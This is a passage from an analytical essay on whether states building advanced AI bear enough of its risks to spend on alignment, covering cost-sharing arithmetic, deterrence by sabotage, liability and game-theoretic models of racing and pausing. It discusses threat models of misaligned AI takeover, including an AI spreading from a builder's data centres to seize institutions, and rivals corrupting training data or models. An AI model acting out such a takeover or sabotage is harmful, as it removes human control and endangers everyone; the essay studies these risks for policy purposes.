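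These totals convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity also accounts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. On this measure, China has 19.6% of world output, according to Statistics Times' *Countries by projected GDP* (2025). The US economy is the same size on either measure because American prices are the standard, but the world total rises to $222.8 trillion for 2026 in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), so the American share falls to about 14%.

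| Builder | Share of world population | Share of output at market exchange rates | Share of output at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 20% |

Measuring harm by population counts every life equally, while measuring it by output gives more weight to people in rich countries, partly because they own more that an AI could destroy and partly because they can pay more to protect themselves. The choice hardly matters for China, where income per head is close to the world average, but it matters a great deal for the United States, where output per head is about six times the average at market exchange rates.

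The internalized cost to the United States is about $3,400 trillion at $10 million a life, however foreign losses are valued. The harm to others is roughly $80,000 trillion if foreign lives are also worth $10 million each, but about $10,000 trillion if losses are proportional to output at market exchange rates. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, valuing lives equally seems right, because an Indian farmer loses as much by dying as an American lawyer does, though he could not have paid as much to prevent it. Output is a better guide when the AI disrupts trade or destroys property and leaves most people alive.

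### Future generations

If future people count, the total harm is much larger, but the builder's share of it need not fall. Suppose that ten more generations would have lived, each as large as today's population and with the same proportion of Americans. Counting them makes the loss of life from an extinction 11 times as large, and Americans still account for 4% of it.

The share is smaller if the government acts only for people alive today. Living Americans are about 0.4% of all the people in this example, and living Chinese about 1.6%. No present government fully represents future people, and future foreigners are in a worse position, because even a government that planned centuries ahead for its own nation would leave them out.

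Ten generations is an arbitrary number. A longer future would shrink the share of the harm that a short-sighted government counts to almost nothing, but the effect on spending can be surprisingly small.

### How much safety is missing

Suppose a builder spends *x* on alignment and each further dollar removes the same fraction of the risk that remains. The risk of catastrophe is then

*p*0 · exp(−*x*/*k*),

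where *p*0 is the risk if nobody spends anything and *k* measures how expensive safety is. Every extra *k* of spending cuts the remaining risk by about 63%.

The builder wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss, which is

*x* + *p*0 · exp(−*x*/*k*) · *H_b*.

Another dollar spent on safety lowers the builder's expected loss by the remaining risk times *H_b*/*k*. The builder stops spending when this saving falls to one dollar, which happens at a remaining risk of *k*/*H_b*. A decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would continue until the risk fell to *k*/(*H_b* + *H_o*). The builder therefore leaves 1/*q* times as much risk as that decision-maker would. Since each additional *k* of spending reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion, closing the gap takes only *k* · ln(1/*q*) in further spending, where ln is the natural logarithm.

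Suppose the builder is the United States, *k* is $1 trillion, *p*0 is 10%, *H_b* is $3,400 trillion and *q* is 4%. The builder would spend about $5.8 trillion, leaving a risk of 0.03%. The best amount for the world as a whole would be about $9 trillion, leaving a risk of 0.0012%. The builder would spend nearly two-thirds of that amount, but the remaining risk would be 25 times as high.

When the builder stops spending, the world's total expected loss is still $25 trillion. Spending the missing $3.2 trillion would reduce that loss to $1 trillion. But the builder would receive only 4% of the benefit, a little under $1 trillion, so it has no selfish reason to spend more.

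Lower shares add to the missing spending slowly, as the following figures show for the same *k*:

| Losses that the builder counts | *q* | Remaining risk is too high by a factor of | Missing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US losses, by output at market exchange rates | 26% | 3.8 | $1.3 trillion |
| Chinese losses, by population | 17% | 5.9 | $1.8 trillion |
| US losses, by population | 4% | 25 | $3.2 trillion |
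| Living Americans only, with ten future generations in the total | 0.4% | 250 | $5.5 trillion |

On these assumptions, Barnett and the writers who stress externalities are both partly right. Self-interest leads the builder to do most of the useful spending, but the world is still exposed to far too much risk.

A low share does more harm when the builder thinks the initial risk is small. If the US government puts *p*0 at 0.01%, its own expected loss is only $0.34 trillion, so the first trillion dollars of safety is not worth buying and it spends nothing. A decision-maker with the same risk estimate who counted everyone's losses would spend about $2.1 trillion, so the externality accounts for all of the missing spending here.

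The small gap in spending also depends on the assumption that safety never gets more expensive to buy. Jensen and colleagues instead assume that safety grows as a power of the computing power devoted to it, and in one of their examples it grows with the square root. If the risk is small and performance stays fixed, the remaining risk then falls with the square root of safety spending, so halving it takes four times the money. If the builder bears 4% of the harm, the world would want about 8.5 times as much safety spending as the builder chooses, though the remaining risk would be only about three times the level the world would want. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, but if alignment follows the square-root curve, treaties and subsidies would have to close a much larger gap in spending.

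A selfish builder is not reckless on either curve when safety is affordable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They recall that when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million. In the main illustration, the world would accept a risk of about 12 in a million and the selfish builder about 290 in a million. A state that accepted a 10% risk would be running 340 times the risk that its own interest justifies. Neglect of foreigners could not explain such a large gap. The state would have to doubt the danger, find safety far more expensive than $1 trillion, or fear losing the race more than it feared its own AI.

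### Sabotage by rivals

Foreign states that stand to suffer can try to penalise the builder for endangering them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten sabotage against any rival that comes close to superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with espionage, then corrupt the project's training data or its finished model. If that failed, it could attack the cooling and power systems of data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres themselves.

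The threat is credible partly because data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still damage it.

It is less clear how far this raises *H_b*, because sabotage destroys a project, whereas an uncontrolled AI might destroy the country. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses much the same thing whether it halts its AI development or suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well keep building and hope that its rivals' sabotage fails.

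Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage can still change how a state builds. They would direct it at especially dangerous methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human supervision. Builders would then have a reason to choose safer methods. Defending a project against attack would also use money that could have gone into research.

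This reply is persuasive only if rivals care how the AI is built. But a powerful AI under its builder's full control also threatens them, so a state that solved alignment completely would still face sabotage. The threat of sabotage discourages states from pursuing superintelligence, but it does much less to encourage care in those that pursue it anyway.

As an invented example, suppose that rivals do reward safer methods, that the project is worth $1 trillion, and that choosing the safer method lowers the chance of sabotage by 20 percentage points. The builder then has an extra incentive of $200 billion to choose it. Cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% is worth $3.4 trillion to the United States, so the extra incentive is small for a government that believes in the danger. But it may be the only incentive for a government that doesn't, because officials who dismiss misalignment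 as science fiction can still take a foreign cyberattack seriously.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence by sabotage is likely to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Some states may also be unable to do enough damage to a project they fear, and might then see few alternatives to more drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

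A war would raise the builder's losses far more than sabotage would. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a nuclear-armed rival carried out such a threat, the builder's losses could approach those of a catastrophe caused by the AI itself. But a rival that feared domination would have the same motive to attack a perfectly aligned project. Better alignment makes war less likely only to the extent that the rival fears misalignment, and only if the builder can prove its system is safe.

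### Retaliation after the harm

Nuclear deterrence makes an attacker count harm to its enemy, because the enemy can return it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this with a simple formula. A first strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from nuclear war, and *I* is a cost the attacker pays in any event. If *D* is 100 and *I* is zero, the prize must exceed 100 when the strike has an even chance of success. It must exceed 900 when the chance is one in ten. The more reliably the victim can strike back, the more of the damage the attacker has to count as its own.

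*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that no such threat of retaliation exists in a race to AGI. If the leader's AI works, the leader dominates every rival and need not fear them. If the AI is misaligned, it ruins the rivals as completely as the leader. They may have nothing left to retaliate with, and punishing a builder that has already lost everything would not add to its loss. Retaliation therefore adds almost nothing to *H_b* in a worldwide takeover.

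The victims of a smaller failure would survive and could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. If a foreign state's misaligned AI disabled the American power grid, the United States might not believe it was an accident, or might not wait to find out. The state that built the AI could suffer far more from the response than from the failure.

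This could greatly raise *H_b* for the failures most likely to look like acts of war, but most failures would not look like that. An AI that steals money from foreign banks or makes mistakes in foreign hospitals would more likely lead to sanctions or lost sales. Victims may also be unable to trace the damage to its source. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI can make cyberattacks harder to attribute, and the builder of a rogue system has a strong reason to keep quiet.

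Suppliers could retaliate more gently by withholding hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A builder that needs foreign chips or machinery might take more care to keep its suppliers' trust. A state that makes its own chips would feel less of this pressure, so the self-sufficiency that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to the United States would weaken it.

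### Liability and the case of Cosmos 954

Compensation would be the most direct way to make the builder bear the harm it does to others. If a state had to pay for a fraction *f* of the harm it did abroad, its own loss would rise from *H_b* to *H_b* + *f* × *H_o*. With full compensation, it would want as much safety as is best for the world as a whole.

A rare test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada and the United States searched a vast area for the pieces. The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

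The law strongly favoured Canada. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. Canada and the Soviet Union both belonged to the convention, and the satellite was clearly Soviet. Canada still had to argue that debris on its land counted as damage to property, and it recovered about half of what it claimed and roughly a fifth of what it had spent.

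Liability for even a fifth of the foreign harm would matter if it applied to AI. In the earlier illustration, with *H_b* at 100 and *H_o* at 900, it would raise the builder's loss from 100 to 280. A measure that cut the risk by 2 percentage points would then be worth 5.6 to the builder instead of 2, so the builder would now accept it at a cost of 5.

There are several reasons to expect a lower rate. No equivalent treaty makes states liable for their AI without proof of fault. Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, a government is not automatically responsible for what private companies do, so a foreign victim would usually have to show that the government directed the company or failed in a duty to prevent the harm. International courts also generally need the consent of both states before they can hear a case, and a powerful state can refuse to give it.

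The Soviet payment was also small enough for a superpower to make for the sake of good relations. Eight years after the satellite fell, the Chernobyl accident did far more damage abroad, and the Soviet Union paid foreign governments nothing for it. Compensation for harm from AI could be more than even the richest state could pay. If a misaligned American system killed 1% of the people outside the United States, compensation at $10 million a life would come to about $790 trillion, or 25 years of US output.

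If states agreed on a treaty beforehand, liability could therefore raise *H_b* substantially for accidents that cause a few million or a few billion dollars in damage. Without a treaty, the expectation of paying probably adds very little. For a takeover, liability adds nothing, because the builder would no longer control the money it owed.

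## Whether a loss that every state shares can restrain a race

A government may accept that a misaligned AI could destroy its country and still see little point in slowing down, because it expects a rival's AI to bring the same danger. On this view, the builder-specific cost matters more than *H_b*, and that cost is close to zero when the catastrophe is worldwide.

Carl Shulman argued in May 2025, in the discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, that a competitor considers only the risk it adds to what its rival would impose, rather than the whole risk it imposes on the world. Suppose a rival's project already creates a 10% risk of catastrophe and a second project would raise it to 12%. A state deciding whether to start the second project weighs the extra 2 percentage points against the benefits of being ahead, even though it would face the full 12% risk. Shulman expects that future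 American and Chinese governments, faced with powerful AI and evidence of misalignment, would want to take time for safety work if it weren't for each other.

Barnett doubted that competition pushes the pace of AI development far from what would be best for everyone. He argued that if AI companies really wanted everyone to slow down and kept going only because of their rivals, they should be lobbying for international restraint, and he knew of no such lobbying. The evidence has since shifted. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms, so the support may not be wholly about safety, but it is roughly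 what Shulman's argument predicts.

Shulman had earlier helped build a model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom. Teams in the model trade safety for speed, and a disaster gives every team a payoff of zero. A team that regards its rivals as complete enemies also gets zero if one of them wins safely, so disaster is no worse for it than defeat. If cutting safety from 100% to 85% raises such a team's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, its chance of a safe victory rises from 50% to 59.5%, so it cuts safety.

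### How the cost of ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on when a state deploys. Two states can each deploy AGI. The one that does so first, the leader, pays an investment *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader gains a prize *V*. Otherwise both states are ruined, at a cost of *D* to each. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

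leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π.

If the investment is 1, the chance of safety is 0.9 and each state's loss from ruin is 100, a state deploys once the prize exceeds 1.1. It would need a prize of 12.2 to break even, and the two states together would need 23.3. *Strategic Preemption* calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region", because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose. With a prize of 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5, but the follower expects to lose 10, so leading is still better.

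Making ruin worse only widens this range. If its cost doubles to 200, the break-even prize rises to 23.3 while the prize that triggers deployment stays at 1.1. (The paper's proof that the range exists prints a condition that does not follow from these thresholds. The thresholds are enough on their own: when the follower gets nothing, the range exists whenever ruin is possible and costly.)

The probability of ruin doesn't cancel in the same way, because a state whose AI fails wins no prize. With a prize of 2, the state would wait if the chance of safety were only 0.5. So a state in this model responds to danger only because it lowers the state's chance of winning the prize.

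The paper proposes two ways to restore caution. States could agree to share the prize, or an authority could make the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if its AI is unsafe. Small amounts of either have little effect. Promising the follower a quarter of the prize raises the trigger from 1.1 to 2.2, and so does a deposit of 10. Raising the trigger to 23.3 would take a share of about 48% or a deposit of 200, which is twice what one state would lose from ruin. The paper concedes that nobody could post so much. Sharing income looks more feasible than sharing power, and a state that had just gained dominance over its rival could break its promise to share.

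### What happens if the state waits

The cancellation depends on what the state expects to happen if it holds back. In the model, a rival then deploys an equally risky system at the same moment, so waiting buys no safety whatsoever. Without that assumption, and with no prize for the follower, the state deploys when

*V* > [*I* + (risk if it deploys − risk if it waits) × *D*] / π.

The difference in the brackets is Shulman's increment. It is zero in the original model, but it need not be.

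| What the state expects if it waits | Prize that triggers deployment, ruin costing 100 | Same, ruin costing 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival deploys, 0.90 chance of safety | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rival deploys, 0.95 chance of safety | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Nobody deploys | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| Rival deploys, 0.85 chance of safety | −4.4 | −10 |

If the rival's system has a 95% chance of being safe, waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, and the trigger rises from 1.1 to 6.7. A 50% chance that the rival never deploys has the same effect because it also halves the risk. In both cases, the state becomes more willing to wait as ruin becomes worse.

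A rival that is merely slower would also help. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that safety improves with research time, along the curve π = 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ the speed of learning. On that curve, a project that reaches π = 0.9 after ten years reaches 0.95 after thirteen. If holding back made the rival deploy three years later, after three more years of safety research, the state would have good reason to hold back. The comparison between leader and follower omits this benefit because it evaluates both at the same moment. That seems right for two projects about to finish on the same day, but too pessimistic for most of the years before.

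The result reverses when a state thinks its rival is less careful. If it rates the rival's AI 0.85 safe, the trigger is negative, so the state would deploy even an AI that was worthless to it, to prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Greater fear of ruin makes it more eager to deploy. *Strategic Preemption* calls this the "saviour's trap" and finds the reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. Both sides can reason this way at once. If each government believes that its own system is 0.9 safe and its rival's is 0.85, at least one is wrong, but both will rush.

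### Alignment that costs money but no time

Even where the loss from ruin cancels completely out of the decision about when to deploy, a state that is going to deploy anyway still bears that loss in full if its AI fails. In the example, with a prize of 5, one more percentage point of safety is worth 1.05 to the leader, of which 1.00 comes from avoiding ruin and 0.05 from a better chance at the prize. The total exceeds its whole investment in the AI. A racing state therefore has a strong selfish reason to invest in any alignment work that doesn't slow it down.

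By the same reasoning, a state that expected to come second would gain 1 from each point of safety its rival added, so it might benefit from giving its alignment research away. A government that feared defeat as much as ruin would gain nothing from this, since it would only be trading ruin for defeat.

Better alignment can also make a state more willing to deploy early. If only one state raises the chance that its AI is safe from 0.90 to 0.91, ruin becomes less likely when that state deploys than when its rival does, and the smallest prize that would lead it to deploy falls from 1.1 to zero. *Strategic Preemption* reports preliminary analysis suggesting that this happens whenever states invest different amounts in safety research. The research still lowers the risk from that state's AI at any given date, but the state may lose some of that benefit by deploying earlier.

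### When a state would pause for its own sake

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They model two states competing to build superintelligence, each of which either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. *C* has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. A state's expected payoff is

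chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*],

where *s* is the chance that its own AI is safe if it wins and *s*′ is the same for its rival. Pausing gives a safety of 1. Racing gives 0.85, which the authors base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

Racing also improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. With σ at 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable but pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If losing safely is worth nothing, the possible outcomes for two equally capable states are as follows:

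| | State's chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| State races, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| State pauses, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the state's chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so pausing is better if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe victory by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, so a catastrophe must be more than 8.9 times as bad for pausing to be better.

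In general, pausing is best against a pausing rival when

*C* > *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *P* − 1,

and against a racing rival when

*C* > *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *P* − 1.

Here *s* is the safety of a racing state, *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, and *P* is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice.

For equal rivals, this means that both race below 1.6 and both pause above 8.9. Between those values, each does best to copy the other, so a joint pause and a race are both stable.

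Both thresholds fall if the contest matters less or depends more on luck. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, they drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ is 0.2, a state that races against a pausing rival wins only 68% of the time, and the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 2.2.

A large lead also makes a joint pause easier. Suppose the front runner has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. By the formulas, it pauses even against a racing rival once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The laggard keeps racing until the loss exceeds 3.6 times that value, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above that threshold both pause, whereas racing between equal rivals remains stable until the loss reaches 8.9 times the value of a safe win.

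How large *C* is for a real state depends heavily on how bad it thinks defeat would be. If the extinction of the American population costs the United States $3,400 trillion, as the earlier arithmetic implied, then *C* exceeds 8.9 as long as winning instead of losing is worth less than about $380 trillion, or 12 years of US output. If only one takeover in four would kill the population, and the others are counted as costing nothing, the limit falls to three years of output. Judging by these rough figures, a government that measured its losses in lives would often find a pause worthwhile, while one that thought a Chinese victory was nearly as bad as extinction would not.

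Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost of misalignment as higher. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite the US executive order on AI safety of October 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments give up much less by signing declarations and founding institutes than they would by pausing, so these steps show that governments have noticed the danger but give little evidence of how they would weigh it against losing the race.

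### How much trust a joint pause needs

In the middle range, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is true of the whole contest for superintelligence, which they call a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and races only because it fears that the other will.

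Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that arrangements for checking compliance could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

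The one in nine comes straight from the invented payoffs, and a smaller gap between joint restraint and racing alone demands more trust. In the model that Roussel and colleagues built, with equal rivals and σ at 0.1, the confidence a state needs falls steeply as the catastrophe gets worse:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to a safe win | Confidence that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
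| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |

Katzke and Futerman get their large gap from three dangers: a war started by a rival that fears defeat, the loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power in whoever controls the AI at home. Only the loss of control involves misalignment. The other two, like the threat of sabotage, give a state a reason to stay out of the race but not necessarily to make its AI safer.

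They also describe a case in which the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't restrain a state. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which would mean either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about national survival and considers those outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if inspections or an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10%. Making loss of control worse for both countries wouldn't change the decision unless the government came to consider it worse than Chinese dominance.

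*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the simplest account of the role of trust. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, less than one half, of reaching AGI first.

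Therefore, a country that accelerates alone has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone comes first three times in four, the expected gain is 20. If the shared loss *c* is below 20, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. If it is above 20, neither wants to be the first to accelerate.

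If the rival is already accelerating, however, a state bears the shared loss *c* whether or not it accelerates too. Accelerating still brings it a gain of 20 and does not increase the loss, so the calculation is the same as in *Strategic Preemption* for any value of *c*.

A country that is unsure what its rival will do should keep to the baseline pace when

chance that the rival does the same > expected gain / *c*.

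If the shared loss is 30, a state must be at least 67% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, but 10% is enough if the loss is 200. A larger shared loss therefore makes restraint possible on weaker evidence, but no loss is large enough to restrain a state that is certain its rival will race.

Abraham and colleagues add that countries earn something from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% in each round, and until then a country that abandons joint restraint earns 2 more per round than it would by staying cautious. Restraint is then stable only if the shared cost exceeds 38, rather than 20. If caution earned more before AGI, perhaps because customers preferred reliable systems, a smaller shared cost would be enough. At present, the faster developer probably earns more.

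### When rivals can see and respond to each other

In these models each state chooses once, or commits to a policy, but Fudenberg and Koh let two competitors adjust their speed continuously while watching each other. They model firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

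The risk depends only on the leader, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer for as long as it stays ahead. Its rival may catch up, but may also stop at the same point, because it too stands to lose everything in a disaster. Restraint is possible here because each firm can count on the other to fear a disaster that would hurt them both.

For their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh often let a firm's own progress raise its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If safety research also advances at half the top speed of AI development and the rate of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, the outcome depends on that rate:

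- Below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown, because racing is worth the risk.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable.
- Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes AI safer and also makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

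In the middle range, a small gain from racing can still be enough to prevent a pause. In one example, a firm with a small lead could hold back until its racing rival caught up, then race again. This would earn it 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a year while safety research moves at half speed, it can build up half a year's lead before its rival reacts. For part of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh identify a limit on this delay, beyond which joint restraint is unworkable. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay.

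States would find that harder to accept than firms would. Katzke and Futerman cite research on arms control by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that inspections revealing enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about monitoring superintelligence projects because the data centres would be huge and easy to see. But satellite images can show how many buildings there are without showing how capable the AI inside them is, and the delay Fudenberg and Koh describe concerns capability. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to detect.

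Openness can also be dangerous near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption* agrees that a leader will take its time if it can see that its rival is years behind, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may deploy whatever it has, however unsafe. The paper therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the prize, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

### Why the models disagree

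All of these models include a catastrophe that both sides would suffer. Their conclusions about restraint differ because they rest on different assumptions about how far one state can lower the risk by holding back.

| Model | What the rival does | Risk if the state goes ahead | Risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption* | Deploys an equally safe AI | 10% | 10% |
| Roussel and colleagues | Races | 15% | 12.3% |
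| Roussel and colleagues | Pauses | 12.3% | 0% |
| Abraham and colleagues | Accelerates | Full added risk | Full added risk |
| Abraham and colleagues | Keeps to the baseline pace | Full added risk | No added risk |

The 2.7-point gap in the second row arises because, in the model, a state that pauses still wins the race 18% of the time, and with a perfectly safe AI. This is questionable, since it sounds more like slow and careful development than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues have in mind. A state that really stopped would lose to a racing rival, so the risk would be 15% whether it stopped or raced. There would then be no threshold of 8.9, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state stop alone. Their case for a unilateral pause therefore depends on a pausing state still being able to win, though their case for a joint pause does not.

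Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. This seems likely for misalignment, because two hurried projects give two chances of failure and a state that withdrew would remove one of them. Withdrawing would also reduce the risk if it let the other side slow down. *Strategic Preemption* rules out both effects, since only one state deploys and it does so on schedule. A state that would suffer more from its own AI's failure than from a rival's has a further reason to hold back, though this matters less the closer the failure comes to killing everyone.

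*Strategic Preemption* responds that Abraham and colleagues' model describes the period before a race begins, when countries can still choose to cooperate, and that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is a given. But whether the rival keeps racing is partly its own choice. It faces the same catastrophe and may be continuing only because it expects the other side to. Each state can be right that the other will race, even though both would be better off if neither did. Taking the rival's acceleration as given is more realistic late in a race, since a government that believes its rival is a week from deployment can no longer do much to slow it. A shared loss will therefore probably have to restrain states years earlier, if it does so at all.

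For a shared loss to restrain a race, both governments also have to believe in it. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the danger, and Roussel and colleagues assign both the same loss from a catastrophe. In the example where accelerating alone brings a gain of 20, a government that put the shared loss at 15 would accelerate whatever it expected its rival to do. If the other government knew this, it would do best to accelerate too, even if it put the loss at 2,000.

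## How takeover and limited accidents divide the harm

A state gains more by holding back when the danger comes mainly from its own AI. Whether the danger does come mainly from its own AI depends on the kind of failure and where it happens.

### Four cases

| Case | Size of *H_b* | Internalized share *q* | Builder-specific cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide takeover | As large as it can be | About 4% for the United States and 17% for China | Close to zero as a share of *H_b* |
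| Takeover that stays in the builder's state | Equally large | Close to 100% | Nearly all of *H_b* |
| Accident inside the builder's borders or armed forces | Usually small | Close to 100% | Nearly all of *H_b* |
| Accident abroad | Usually smaller still | Low | Small, and sometimes negative |

The percentages for a worldwide takeover assume that it kills everyone and that every life counts equally.

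In a worldwide takeover, the AI would probably start in the builder's data centres and gain control of the builder's institutions first. It could then reach other countries through networks, exports or people it had persuaded to help. The builder might be able to shut it down early on, but Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a superintelligence would come before it became one. Since everyone loses everything in the end, the builder's extra loss comes only from losing it sooner. If the average American has 40 years left to live, dying a month before the rest of the world adds about 0.2% to the loss. That is a tiny share of *H_b*, but at $10 million a life it comes to about $7 trillion. The true figure is probably lower, because a month spent watching the catastrophe approach from another country would be worth less than an ordinary month.

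In a takeover that stays in one state, the AI controls the builder's government, armed forces and economy but not those of other countries. The builder can no longer contain it, so any rescue would have to come from abroad. Other countries might cut network links, withhold chips or use force. Nearly all of the builder's loss comes from the failure happening in its own country, because it would have survived the same failure in a rival's.

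An accident inside the builder's borders might involve an AI that shuts down part of the power grid, or a fleet of drones that attacks its own side in an exercise. The accident harms operators, soldiers and nearby residents, and the harm spreads further only through shared networks and markets. The builder's engineers and emergency services can usually contain it. Self-interest gives the builder the clearest reason to prevent this kind of accident, because the state that chose the AI also suffers the damage and has to repair it. A similar accident in a rival's country would do the builder little harm, and might even help it.

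An accident abroad might happen in a hospital or bank that uses the builder's AI. The host government can stop using the product, but usually only the builder can retrain it, so the party best able to correct the fault loses least from it. The builder's losses are mainly lost sales, compensation and diplomatic trouble, unless the victims mistake the accident for an attack.

The builder-specific cost of an accident abroad can even be negative. If a state's hospitals run a rival's AI, the state may lose more when that AI fails at home than when its own AI fails abroad. Self-interest would lead the state to replace the imported AI with its own, but this would not make the AI it exports safer.

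A state thus has the most to lose from a worldwide takeover, but the least reason to care whose AI causes it. A domestic accident would do the state little harm, though almost all of that harm depends on its own AI.

### Whether a takeover could stay in one country

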